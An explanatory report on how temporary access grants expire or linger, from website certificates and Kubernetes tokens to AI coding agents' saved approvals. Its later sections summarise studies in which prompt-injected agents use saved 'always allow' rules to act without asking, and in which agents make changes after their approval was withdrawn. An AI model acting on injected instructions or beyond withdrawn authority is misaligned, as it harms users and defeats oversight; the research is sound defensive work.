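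Some systems create a temporary account for each task, which has to be deleted afterwards. Others temporarily give an existing account a more powerful role. Google Cloud's tool does the latter, attaching a time condition to the role and also removing the role at the end. Automatic revocation can fail, as it does with Vault's irrevocable leases, so the Cloud Security Alliance's claim that it leaves "no lingering risk" is too strong.

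Just-in-time access can greatly reduce the time during which powerful rights are active. An administrator with standing access has her rights for all 168 hours of the week. If she instead activates them for two four-hour periods, they are active for only 8 hours, so an intruder who took over her account at a random moment would have about a 5 percent chance of finding them active.

The benefit is much smaller if the intruder can activate the role too. If the system approves requests automatically, an intruder with the administrator's login can request the rights. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, but someone then has to be available to approve legitimate requests overnight.

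### Ending access after an event or a number of uses

A fixed time limit is a guess at how long someone will need access. Ending access when a particular event occurs can be more accurate. Spring, a set of tools for building software, includes a component that connects programs to Vault. When a program shuts down, the component revokes the program's renewable leases, which ends its database account. If operators switch this feature off, the account can remain usable after the program has stopped.

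The program may crash before carrying out its shutdown steps, so the lease still needs a time limit. Gray and Cheriton set out to solve this problem. While the program is running, the component also renews each lease automatically just before it expires, up to a maximum term, even if the program no longer needs the database.

Vault can also limit how many times a program may use a login secret. If the limit is one, a stolen copy is useless once the program has logged in. But an unused secret never reaches its limit, so it needs a time limit too. In *Huge number of files in storage*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, an operator traced a large build-up of old files to login secrets that never expired. Their time and use limits were both set to zero, which means no limit.

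A limit on uses doesn't prevent derived grants either, since one administrator login is enough to create a permanent account.

### How common just-in-time access is

In a November 2025 survey of 500 US workers in technical roles, only 1 percent said their organization had fully implemented a modern just-in-time access model, and 91 percent said at least half of their organization's privileged access was always on. The research firm Censuswide ran the survey for CyberArk (2026), a company that sells access controls.

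The 1 percent represents about five people, so the true share could easily be half or double that. It also leaves out organizations that use just-in-time access for some systems but not others. The 91 percent figure is more informative, but the average share of privileged access that is always on across the respondents' organizations could still be anywhere from about 45 to 95 percent. The figures are also employees' estimates, not measurements, and CyberArk benefits if customers think they are behind. Even so, temporary grants would be the norm only if standing access were far less common than respondents believe.

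In the same survey, 63 percent of respondents admitted that employees bypass controls to work faster. Just-in-time access could make this more tempting, because it makes people wait for rights they used to have all the time.

CyberArk also found that 45 percent apply the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people, and that 33 percent lack clear policies on AI access. Where most access is always on, applying the same controls probably means that agents have standing access too. Just-in-time access would limit this, but periods chosen for people may be too long for software. If an agent with a four-hour grant finished the repair in ten minutes, it would keep administrator rights for another 3 hours and 50 minutes unless something ended the grant sooner.

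## How reliably do self-expiring grants end?

Expiry usually ends the credential on time. It ends usable access less reliably, because some systems ignore end dates and an open session can continue after its permission expires. Derived grants, such as a login key the engineer added to the payment server, often remain after the original grant expires. An expired grant is therefore most likely to pass the record test and least likely to pass the remnant test.

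Website certificates are the best-measured kind of expiring grant. Their end dates are checked by browsers, which the certificate holder doesn't control, so certificates show how well expiry works under good conditions.

### Website certificates

A website proves its identity to a browser with a private key, which only the site's operator should have. A certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust, confirms that the operator controls the domain name and issues a certificate linking the name to the key. Browsers reject the certificate after it expires. Until then, anyone who has the key and can divert visitors to another server can impersonate the site.

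The facts a certificate vouches for can change before it expires. For example, a domain's owner may sell it and keep a key that still works for the buyer's site. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) measured how often such changes leave a third party with a valid key. They collected 5 billion certificates from public logs covering March 2013 to May 2023. They compared these with lists of revoked certificates, registration records for .com and .net domains, and daily scans of the records that direct traffic to websites.

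The researchers looked for exposed keys, domains with new owners, and domains whose owners had left a company that managed their certificates and held the keys. They could identify departures from only one such company, Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for many websites. They also simulated a limit on certificate lifetimes. They moved up the end date of every stale certificate that lasted longer than the limit, then recounted the days a third party would have held a valid key.

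| Event | Period | Stale certificates | Median time still valid | Fewer stale days with a 215-day limit | With a 90-day limit | With a 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone exposed or stole the key | Oct. 2021–May 2023 | 286,000 | 398 days | 44% | 75% | 90% |
| The domain got a new owner | Apr. 2013–July 2021 | 7.7 million | 90 days | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| The owner left Cloudflare | Aug.–Oct. 2022 | 854,000 | 300 days | 45% | 75% | 98% |

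These certificates covered about 4.5 million domains. The researchers treat the counts as minimums because the counts exclude domains that changed hands without a new registration and customers who left other companies. The count of exposed keys is less typical of a normal year, because more than 65 percent of those revocations followed a single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy.

Someone can hold a valid key without misusing it. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owners, about 1 percent were linked to malware or malicious web addresses while they had a stale certificate. Ma and colleagues had no data on whether anyone used the old keys.

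How a shorter certificate lifetime helps depends on how long after issue the key is exposed or the domain changes owners. Only 1 percent of the key exposures came more than 90 days after issue, so a 90-day limit would have prevented almost none of them. But it would have cut the typical exposure from 398 days to about 90, which is why stale days fall by three quarters. Among domains that changed owners, 56 percent did so more than 90 days after issue. Those certificates would already have expired under a 90-day limit, unless the seller had renewed them.

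The simulation assumes that nobody would have renewed, so its estimates are optimistic. In an earlier reduction, browsers cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 to 398 days in September 2020, but the average stale period after a change of owner was no shorter in 2021 than in 2020. This comparison is a weak test of the change because 825-day certificates issued just before it could last until late 2022, long after the ownership data end.

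Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Managed TLS Under Migration*, set up test domains on four hosting platforms, waited for each platform to obtain a certificate, then moved the domains elsewhere and kept connecting to the old servers. All four platforms kept presenting the old certificate until it expired. None revoked it or obtained a new one, so each certificate stopped being valid only because it reached its end date. Four platforms are too few to give a rate.

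Revocation could have ended the access sooner, but only if browsers had checked for it. According to Ma and colleagues, Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary website certificates for revocation in 2023. Browsers that did check often accepted a certificate if they got no response, so an impostor who could block the check could keep using a revoked certificate. A browser can check a certificate's end date without contacting a server.

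### The move to shorter lifetimes

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for public website certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) calls the enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable" and argues that revocation is not. It cites Ma's study among its reasons for shortening certificates' lives. Issuers voted 25 to 0 for the ballot, with five abstentions, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it.

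According to Helme, who writes about web security, the maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 to 200 days for certificates issued from March 15, 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

As of December 2026, only the cut to 200 days has taken effect, and it applies only to new certificates. A certificate issued for 398 days on March 14, 2026 stays valid until mid-April 2027. Well before the rule changed, when Ma and colleagues did their study, Let's Encrypt, Google Trust Services and cPanel were already limiting their certificates to 90 days. If the simulation is roughly right, the present limit would remove slightly more than the 36 to 45 percent of stale days estimated for 215 days, and the 2029 limit would remove about 90 percent.

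### Systems that ignore the end date

An end date works only if the system that checks the credential enforces it. Older Android phones illustrate this. A device accepts a website's certificate if it can trace the certificate's signatures back to a root certificate stored on the device. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, had a root certificate too new for many Android phones to recognize, so it relied on an older one from the company IdenTrust that was due to expire in 2021.

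*Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates* (Aas and Gable, 2020) explains that Android intentionally ignores the end dates of root certificates, so IdenTrust used its old root to vouch for Let's Encrypt's new one for three years, a period that ran past the old root's expiry. The phones kept accepting Let's Encrypt's certificates. According to Let's Encrypt (2023), over a third of Android devices would otherwise have suddenly stopped trusting websites that used them.

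Let's Encrypt and IdenTrust did this openly and checked it with their auditors. But someone reading the old root's end date would have concluded that phones no longer relied on it. Millions still did, so the root failed the use test even though it passed the record test.

Secure Boot, a feature that lets a computer start only with software signed by a trusted party, normally ignores the dates on certificates. Debian (2026), which produces a free operating system, explains that the specification expects computers not to enforce these dates. A technical note published by QEMU, a project that makes software for simulating computers, attributes this to the lack of a reliable clock so early in startup. If the dates were enforced, a wrong clock could stop the computer from starting.

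Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates, issued in 2011, expired on June 24, June 27 and October 19, 2026 (Hicks, 2025, *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*). According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), computers without the replacement certificates still start normally, but they can no longer receive fixes for the startup process or new lists of revoked startup software.

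So expiry left the old trust in place on those computers and removed the means of correcting it. TechSpot reports that flawed startup programs, some dating from 2013, had remained trusted under Microsoft's certificates for years after the flaws became known, because nobody had revoked the programs. A computer that has only the 2011 certificates will keep accepting any such program that its existing revocation list doesn't cover.

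Microsoft could have left more time to replace its certificates. Debian cites a rule of thumb that replacement should begin halfway through a certificate's life, which for 15-year certificates would have been around the start of 2019. Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 and began using them to sign other companies' startup software in October 2025, eight months before the first expiry.

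### Sessions that outlast the role

Even a system that enforces a grant's end time may check it only when a session begins, so a session can outlast the grant. Suppose the engineer's company uses AWS and lets her take on an administrator role between 1 and 5 a.m. Each time she does, AWS issues temporary credentials. According to AWS, these last an hour by default, and an administrator can raise the limit to 12 hours.

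If sessions can last 12 hours and the engineer opens one at 4:59 a.m., she can keep using it until 4:59 p.m. Her permission to open sessions ended at five, as the company intended, but the four-hour grant gave her nearly 16 hours of access. AWS describes such sessions as a challenge for administrators. A company can avoid most of the problem by keeping sessions much shorter than grants, or by limiting each session to the time left on the grant.

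The tool that issued the credentials can also report that access has ended when it hasn't. In *Revoke Lease for an AWS Assume Role Secret*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a Vault user describes revoking a lease on an AWS role. Vault reported success, but the credentials still worked. An auditor who read only Vault's report would have recorded the access as over. The result fits AWS's rule that nobody can revoke such credentials after AWS issues them. When Vault had instead created a separate AWS user, revoking the lease ended the access. The post describes one person's test, but anyone with the same setup can repeat it.

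### Terms extended to avoid breaking things

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, gives each program a token that identifies it to the system's central server. The original tokens had no end date and worked as long as the program's service account existed.

Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019) describes a replacement for tokens that never expired. The new tokens were meant to last between one and two hours, so programs would have to reload them regularly. Many existing programs read their token only once, at startup, and would have stopped working within two hours. The designers therefore made the server issue tokens valid for a year but report the planned lifetime of one to two hours to programs. Programs that reloaded their tokens would still do so on time, and the others would keep running.

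The one-year extension made the tokens last between about 4,400 and 8,800 times as long as intended. The design document describes it as something to use "temporarily during the migration". Kubernetes switched on the new tokens by default in version 1.21, and fourteen versions later, in 1.35, the Kubernetes reference page still lists the extension as on by default. The extension also overrides any shorter maximum an administrator has set. A Tenable security checklist advises administrators to turn it off because a stolen token could otherwise stay valid for a long time.

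Two features limit the damage. Each of these tokens belongs to one running copy of a program. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the server rejects the token once that copy no longer exists, so the token of a program that runs for ten minutes doesn't last a year. The server also records every use of a token past its intended hour or two. An operator who checks those records can find the programs that don't reload, fix them and then switch the extension off, but the records have no effect if nobody checks them.

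The Android arrangement was also an exception made to avoid breaking things, but it had an end date, September 30, 2024. In 2023, Let's Encrypt found that the share of Android devices recognizing its root had risen from 66 to 93.9 percent in about three years, and it decided not to extend the arrangement. The Kubernetes extension has no end date, so each operator has to decide to end it, which is the same weakness that standing access has.

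Some expiring tokens last so long that the end date has no practical effect. According to Red Hat's *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, a feature request for the company's version of Kubernetes, users can create tokens for themselves that last up to 2³² seconds (about 136 years). The system keeps no copy of these tokens, so administrators have no list of them to check. If someone created one during a temporary grant, it would be a derived grant that failed the remnant test, even though it had an expiry date.

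### How renewal stretches a grant

A grant that expires on time can still last indefinitely if somebody keeps renewing it. Let T be the length of each term and q the chance that the holder gets another term when one ends. The grant always lasts for its first term, has a chance q of a second, a chance q² of a third, and so on. Its average total length is therefore:

T × (1 + q + q² + q³ + …) = T/(1 − q)

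For an 8-hour grant, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of each renewal | Average total length | Share of grants lasting more than a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 0% |
| 50% | 16 hours | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 80 hours | 11% |
| 95% | 160 hours | 34% |
| 99% | 800 hours | 81% |

A grant lasts five times as long when the approver accepts 99 percent of requests instead of 95 percent, even though the gap looks small to the approver. Refusals end the grant, and they fall from one request in 20 to one in 100.

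The formula assumes that renewals are independent, so a grant that has been renewed ten times is no more likely to be renewed again than a new grant is. In practice, some grants will be much easier to renew than others. Suppose each renewal has a 91 percent chance of approval for half of the grants and a 99 percent chance for the other half. The average chance is still 95 percent, but the average length is (89 + 800)/2, or about 444 hours, instead of 160. A few grants that everyone approves without thinking can account for most of the total access time.

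Access reviews give a rough idea of how high q might be. At the European company that Groll's team studied, reviewers kept 93.9 percent of permissions, removed 1.2 percent and made no decision on the rest. If these had been renewal decisions on three-month grants, the average life of a grant would have depended heavily on what happened to those without a decision. It would have been about four years if they lapsed and about 21 years if they continued. The company's staff may have needed most of those permissions, so a long average life would not necessarily have been a failure.

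A better measure of failure is how long a grant lasts after the work has finished. Let r be the chance of each renewal from then on. If the work ends at a random point in a term, the average overrun is:

T/2 + T × r/(1 − r)

With 8-hour terms and no renewals after the work is done, the overrun is 4 hours. If approvers grant 95 percent of unneeded renewals, it is 156 hours. One-hour terms would reduce that to about 20 hours if approvers stayed equally strict, but they would have eight times as many requests to consider. If they became careless and approved 99.5 percent of unneeded renewals, the overrun would rise to about 200 hours, longer than with 8-hour terms. Shorter terms therefore help only while a person or system still checks whether the holder needs the access.

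### What expiry costs when it works

Expiry can also end access that people still need. When nobody renews a website's certificate, browsers warn visitors away from a site that may be safe. According to Alibaba Cloud, programs on its Kubernetes service that use an old software library can fail to log in once their year-long tokens expire. The extension delayed the failure by a year, and by then the people responsible for the program may have forgotten it was coming.

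An expired certificate can cause failures far from the system it belongs to. The arrangement that kept old Android phones working relied on Android ignoring a root certificate's expiry date, but it caused trouble for programs using older versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Let's Encrypt explains that those versions reject a set of certificates that includes an expired root, even when they could have confirmed the website's identity without it. It adds that the expiry of a long-lived root certificate from another issuer, Sectigo, had also disrupted services the previous year.

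The most damaging example is the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, where an expired certificate stopped a security device from inspecting encrypted network traffic. The traffic kept flowing, including the data that intruders were taking out, and Equifax noticed suspicious traffic only after it replaced the certificate. The expiry disabled a defense without interrupting anyone's work, so nobody had the usual reason to complain. It didn't let the intruders in, however, and they might have done considerable harm even with the device working.

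Whether expiry makes a system safer therefore depends on what expires and what happens next. An intruder has one less way in after an administrator's temporary rights expire, but is harder to see after a monitoring device's certificate does. The 2026 Secure Boot expiries resemble the Equifax case because computers without the new certificates seem to work normally while their protection gets steadily worse.

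The obvious remedies for such an outage are longer terms and automatic renewal. Managers see the outage at once but may never see the benefit of shorter terms, much as they notice a mistaken removal of access sooner than a mistaken approval. Let's Encrypt and Kubernetes both chose an extension when they expected strict expiry to break many systems. The new certificate limits raised the same worry. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, as calling the cut from 100 to 47 days "too drastic". TWCA feared that websites unable to automate renewal might give up encryption.

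Shorter certificate lifetimes also favor automation because they require more renewals. A company with 1,000 certificates has to renew about 920 a year if they last 398 days and about 7,800 if they last 47. If its staff missed 1 percent of renewals, the number of expired certificates would rise from about 9 a year to 78. Few companies would accept that many, so in practice a 47-day limit requires them to automate renewal.

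### What automatic renewal does to the safeguard

If software renews a grant whenever it is about to expire, without checking anything, q is 1 and the grant never ends. It becomes standing access, although its record shows a series of short terms that all ended on time. Ma and colleagues call automatic issuance a "double-edged sword". Someone about to sell a domain would probably stop renewing its certificate by hand, but a program will keep renewing it until the sale, leaving the seller with a fresh certificate. They also consider automation the only proven way to shorten certificate lifetimes.

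Automatic renewal can preserve the safeguard if it tests whether the original reason for the grant still holds. Certificate authorities do this by checking who controls the domain. None of the four platforms that Ganiuly and colleagues tested obtained a new certificate after the customer had left, as expected if the platforms could no longer pass that check. The probability of renewal, r, therefore drops from practically 1 to zero when a customer leaves. With 47-day certificates, a platform would still hold a valid certificate for an average of about 24 days after a customer left, and for 47 days at most.

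The check has to be recent, though. For a long time, issuers could reuse a successful check for up to 398 days. A former owner could therefore obtain a certificate that was already out of date when issued and stayed valid until 796 days after anyone had last confirmed control of the domain. The Forum's ballot also shortens the reuse period, which will fall to 10 days in 2029, according to Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029*. The longest gap will then be 57 days. Shortening the reuse period matters as much to the overall delay as shortening the certificates.

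Renewal should also replace the secret. Ayrey and Leon, writing for Truffle Security, found widely used tools that reuse the same private key when they renew a certificate. Since certificates are public, a thief with a copy of the key can use it with the new certificate as soon as the old one expires. In that case, a 47-day limit would barely slow the thief, and Ma's estimates for exposed keys would be far too optimistic.

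A defender AI's powers would be harder to renew safely than a certificate. An issuer can automatically test whether someone controls a domain, but no comparable test can confirm that an attack is over, and the best evidence may come from the defender itself. If that evidence decides each renewal, the defender influences r, whereas a website's former host can't influence the domain check. Strict expiry is risky too, because if the defender's access to network traffic lapsed during an attack, the operator could end up in Equifax's position, with intruders moving data past a monitor that could no longer read it.

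## Do AI agents lose their permissions when a task ends?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software gives the model descriptions of the available tools, such as a file editor, a database or a command line. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The software runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action.

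The software around an AI model, not the model, holds any passwords or keys. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually runs with the developer's own access. A server that receives the agent's request can check that the credential is valid, but not whether the developer wanted that action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that systems should check permission each time an agent uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

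Coding agents, which write and run software, have mostly gotten permission by asking the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that its agent Claude Code was designed to ask before running a command or changing a file. Answering these requests repeatedly is tiresome, so many agents also offer an option such as "always allow". Choosing it saves a rule on the user's computer, and the software then allows matching actions without asking.

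Finishing the task doesn't delete the rule. If the agent can still use it, the rule has become residual authority, which is permission that remains usable after the task or context that justified it has ended. The user has granted standing access, though she may remember approving only one command.

### What a saved approval allows

The scope of a saved approval depends on what the software records. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eight coding agents to see how each stores approvals. They tested their reading of the code by approving an action, changing one detail at a time and seeing whether the agent asked for approval again.

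Four of the eight save approvals as rules that later tasks can reuse. To measure how quickly these rules build up, Zhang and colleagues took harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line problems, and identified the approvals each task would save. They then counted how many of the actions in other tasks that would need approval from an agent with no saved rules would now run without a request.

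| Agent | What it saves | Share running without asking after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening words of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command, within one project | 11% |

Goose reached 100 percent after one task. It treats the whole command line as one tool, so a user who permanently approves one command has approved them all. Gemini CLI's approvals are narrower, but a user who approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes the access settings of one file, saves a rule for `chmod` on any file. Gemini CLI's share rose from 12 percent after one task to 44 percent after two.

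Codex and OpenCode had nearly equal results, even though OpenCode's rules are nominally stricter. The results depend on how often later work repeats an approved command, as well as how broadly each rule applies. Codex's rules also apply more widely because it keeps them in one file for all of the user's projects and doesn't record the task or project that prompted each approval. A rule saved for trusted code therefore also applies when the developer opens a stranger's code.

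The other four agents work differently. Cline and Continue keep permissions in their settings, OpenHands remembers an approval only within one conversation, and Aider saves refusals. The high shares therefore depend on particular designs. They also depend on the user saving approvals, since someone who always chose to allow an action just once would accumulate no saved permissions.

### Attacks that use saved approvals

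A saved approval is most dangerous when someone else influences what the agent does. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them. If the user has already saved an approval for that action, the agent won't ask again, and the user loses the last chance to stop it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 508 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They gave six models a history of between 0 and 64 harmless tasks, with approvals saved by tool name, as in Goose. They chose each history without checking whether it would help the attack. An attack succeeds only if three things happen, so its chance of success is a product:

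P(success) = P(attempt) × P(runs without asking, given an attempt) × P(causes the harm, given that it runs)

After 64 tasks, the results were:

| Model | Attempted | Ran without asking | Caused the harm | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.6% | 99.5% | 74.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.2% | 98.2% | 66.7% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.4% | 100% | 74.0% | 11.4% |
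| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 100% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With no saved approvals, the success rate was zero for every model. Saved approvals raised it by as much as 35.1 percentage points, almost entirely through the middle factor. The models didn't become consistently more willing to attempt harmful actions as their histories grew, and Gemini's attempts fell by almost half. Success rates for Llama and Claude stayed near zero because they rarely attempted harmful actions. Claude did so in only one of the 508 cases, and the permission system would have allowed that action.

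More precise approval rules made attacks much less successful. For the four vulnerable models, attack success after 64 tasks fell from 11–35 percent to 2–12 percent when an approval covered only a group of related targets, such as recipients at one email domain, and to 1–4 percent when it covered only the exact file, recipient or account. Some attacks still worked because a later malicious request could involve the same target as an earlier legitimate one.

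Binding each approval to its task reduced the attacks' success rate to zero. The test's design guaranteed this result, because every attack required an action outside the current task. But the agent then has to ask again whenever a new task needs an action the user has already approved, and "always allow" was meant to avoid these repeated requests.

Zhang and colleagues also tested real copies of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose in 55 cases where the approved action stayed the same but something it depended on changed. In one case, the user had permanently approved Goose's use of the command line so that it could run a script. The researchers then altered the script to also create a harmless marker file. Goose ran the altered script in all five attempts with the saved approval. Without it, Goose asked for permission, the researchers refused, and no marker appeared.

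Across the three products, saved approvals raised attack success by 24.9 points on average, with the largest increase in Goose and the smallest in Codex. We can infer little from that average about how often such attacks would work in general, because the researchers started with 133 candidates and kept only those in which the change had a visible effect. In both experiments, nobody approved a harmful request when the agent asked. Real users will sometimes approve one, and the more often they do, the less danger a saved approval adds.

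### How people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual requests.

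Many users avoid permission questions by approving commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 points every five weeks. Five percent of users allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same because the agent can write a program to do anything. So about 97 percent of the users who had saved a rule had in effect approved everything, even though the software can store narrower rules.

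Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission question with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. About 17 percent of testers who saw it early refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who saw it after 50 or more other questions. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its product. Still, a refusal rate that low would be hard to explain by the setting alone.

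If the agent had asked a user about each successful attack behind the 35.1-point increase, and users had refused 13.6 percent of them, about 30 percent of all the attacks would still have succeeded. The saved approvals would then have added only about 5 points. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different commands and attacks, but it suggests that replacing saved approvals with more questions would help much less than the laboratory result implies, and might even make people refuse less often.

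People seem less inclined to approve an agent's actions one at a time as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent.

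Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. Trust may not be the whole reason. Anthropic's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the product required manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people learning to change a setting they never liked. People who disliked giving the agent freedom may also have stopped using it before their 750th session. Whatever the reason, interrupting an agent stops its current action but leaves its saved permissions in place for next time.

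In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. Auto mode also ignores saved rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but narrower rules still let actions skip the classifier.

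However, the broad rules stay in the settings file during auto mode and take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Someone who tested the agent in auto mode could conclude that its broad permissions were gone, even though a single keyboard shortcut would restore them.

### Measuring leftover access step by step

Permissions can also outlast their use within a single task. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to count this. At each step of a task, they take the permissions the agent could use and subtract those the step requires. Adding up the remainders gives the excess exposure:

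Excess exposure = Σ (permissions usable at step *t* but not needed at step *t*)

In their example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. Each step needs one permission, and the total depends on when the agent receives and loses them:

| How the agent gets permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start, none removed | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
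| Each one when needed, none removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each one leased for a single step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the total from 6 points to 3 by removing the access that came too early. The other 3 points come from permissions the agent no longer needs, one at step 2 and two at step 3, and they remain whether it gets its permissions at the start or as needed. Yu and colleagues count these points separately as stale exposure, which is the closest measure of privilege creep and falls only when permissions are removed.

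The totals grow quickly with the length of the task. If a task has *n* steps and each needs a different permission, granting everything at the start gives an excess of *n*(*n* − 1), and granting permissions as needed gives half that. For a 20-step task, the totals would be 380 and 190. Agents now work for hours at a time, so leftover permissions could matter much more than the three-step example suggests.

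Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 12 workflows and report average totals of 26, 13 and 0. The workflows had four to seven steps, and each step needed one new permission. The formula gives exactly these averages for equal numbers of workflows of each length. The results therefore confirm that the software counts correctly, but they don't show anything new about how agents behave.

The zero also follows from the study's design. Yu and colleagues wrote all 12 workflows themselves and marked the permission each step needed, so the lease could begin and end at exactly the right moments. A real system would have to guess what the agent needs next. Yu and colleagues describe the one-step lease as an upper limit on what good timing could achieve, not as a deployable product.

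One small test let a model choose its own actions. Qwen2 7B handled a simulated email task in which a message asked it to send a second, unauthorized email after it had sent the approved one. The unauthorized email went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had lapsed. The agent finished its proper task every time, but that task never required it to reuse an earlier permission, which is where a strict lease would get in the way.

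### Closing a grant when its work is done

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested removing an agent's permissions on coding tasks where it sometimes needed access again. Santos-Grueiro built Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Each task has a written contract that lists the files the agent may use from the start, the further access it may request and the events that end each grant.

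In one task, the agent must add an optional time limit to two connected parts of a program. It begins with access to one file and requests access to the other. Portico checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that the agent must present each time it reads or edits the second file. When the program's tests pass, Portico cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's list of options. The agent may still retain the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

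To determine whether an agent has finished, Portico relies only on events it can confirm, such as the result of tests it ran itself, a signal from the system managing the work, or a decision by an authenticated person. It ignores the agent's own statement that it has finished, so the agent's evidence doesn't determine how long its access lasts, at least for work whose completion a program can test.

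To isolate the effect of removing access, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent then tried to reuse its old access, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, a model was told to misuse an old grant to change files, alter version-control data or contact outside servers. Portico blocked all six attempts, while the version without removal allowed them all.

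A system that never withdraws access will allow reuse, so the second half of each result was certain in advance. The experiments show that Portico successfully removes access when every action passes through it. They don't measure how often an agent would reuse old access unprompted, because the test instructions told the agent to reuse it.

The drop in completed tasks when access was removed is a more informative result. In 42 combinations of coding task and model, agents completed 31 with Portico and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and some models failed to ask for a new grant. Losing about a quarter of the tasks is a large loss, though better contracts would probably reduce it. Santos-Grueiro argues that an unfinished task is at least visible, whereas leftover access can go unnoticed.

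### When approval disappears during a task

An approval can also end while the agent is still relying on it. Suppose an agent reads that it may publish a new version of a program, spends ten minutes preparing the files and then publishes. If the owner withdraws approval in the fifth minute, the agent publishes based on out-of-date information.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested how five models handle this in 18 simulated office and software tasks. The instructions told them to make a change only while the approval, and the facts behind it, still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those facts. Some runs gave the agent no signal. In others it received a notice, or had a tool with which it could check the current status. The table shows how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorized change:

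| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's security filter refused to answer some of the requests.

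Without a signal, all five models mostly went ahead, but in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have found out by rereading the records, yet GPT still made an unauthorized change in 8 of them and Gemma in 13.

Giving an agent a tool to check its permissions is a poor substitute for telling it that they have ended. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized changes by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but helped Gemma and Qwen less. Most of Qwen's failures happened because it sent the final change together with the preparatory steps, before any notice could reach it. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which checked it after its permissions ended in 34 of 36 cases, while Sonnet did so in 12.

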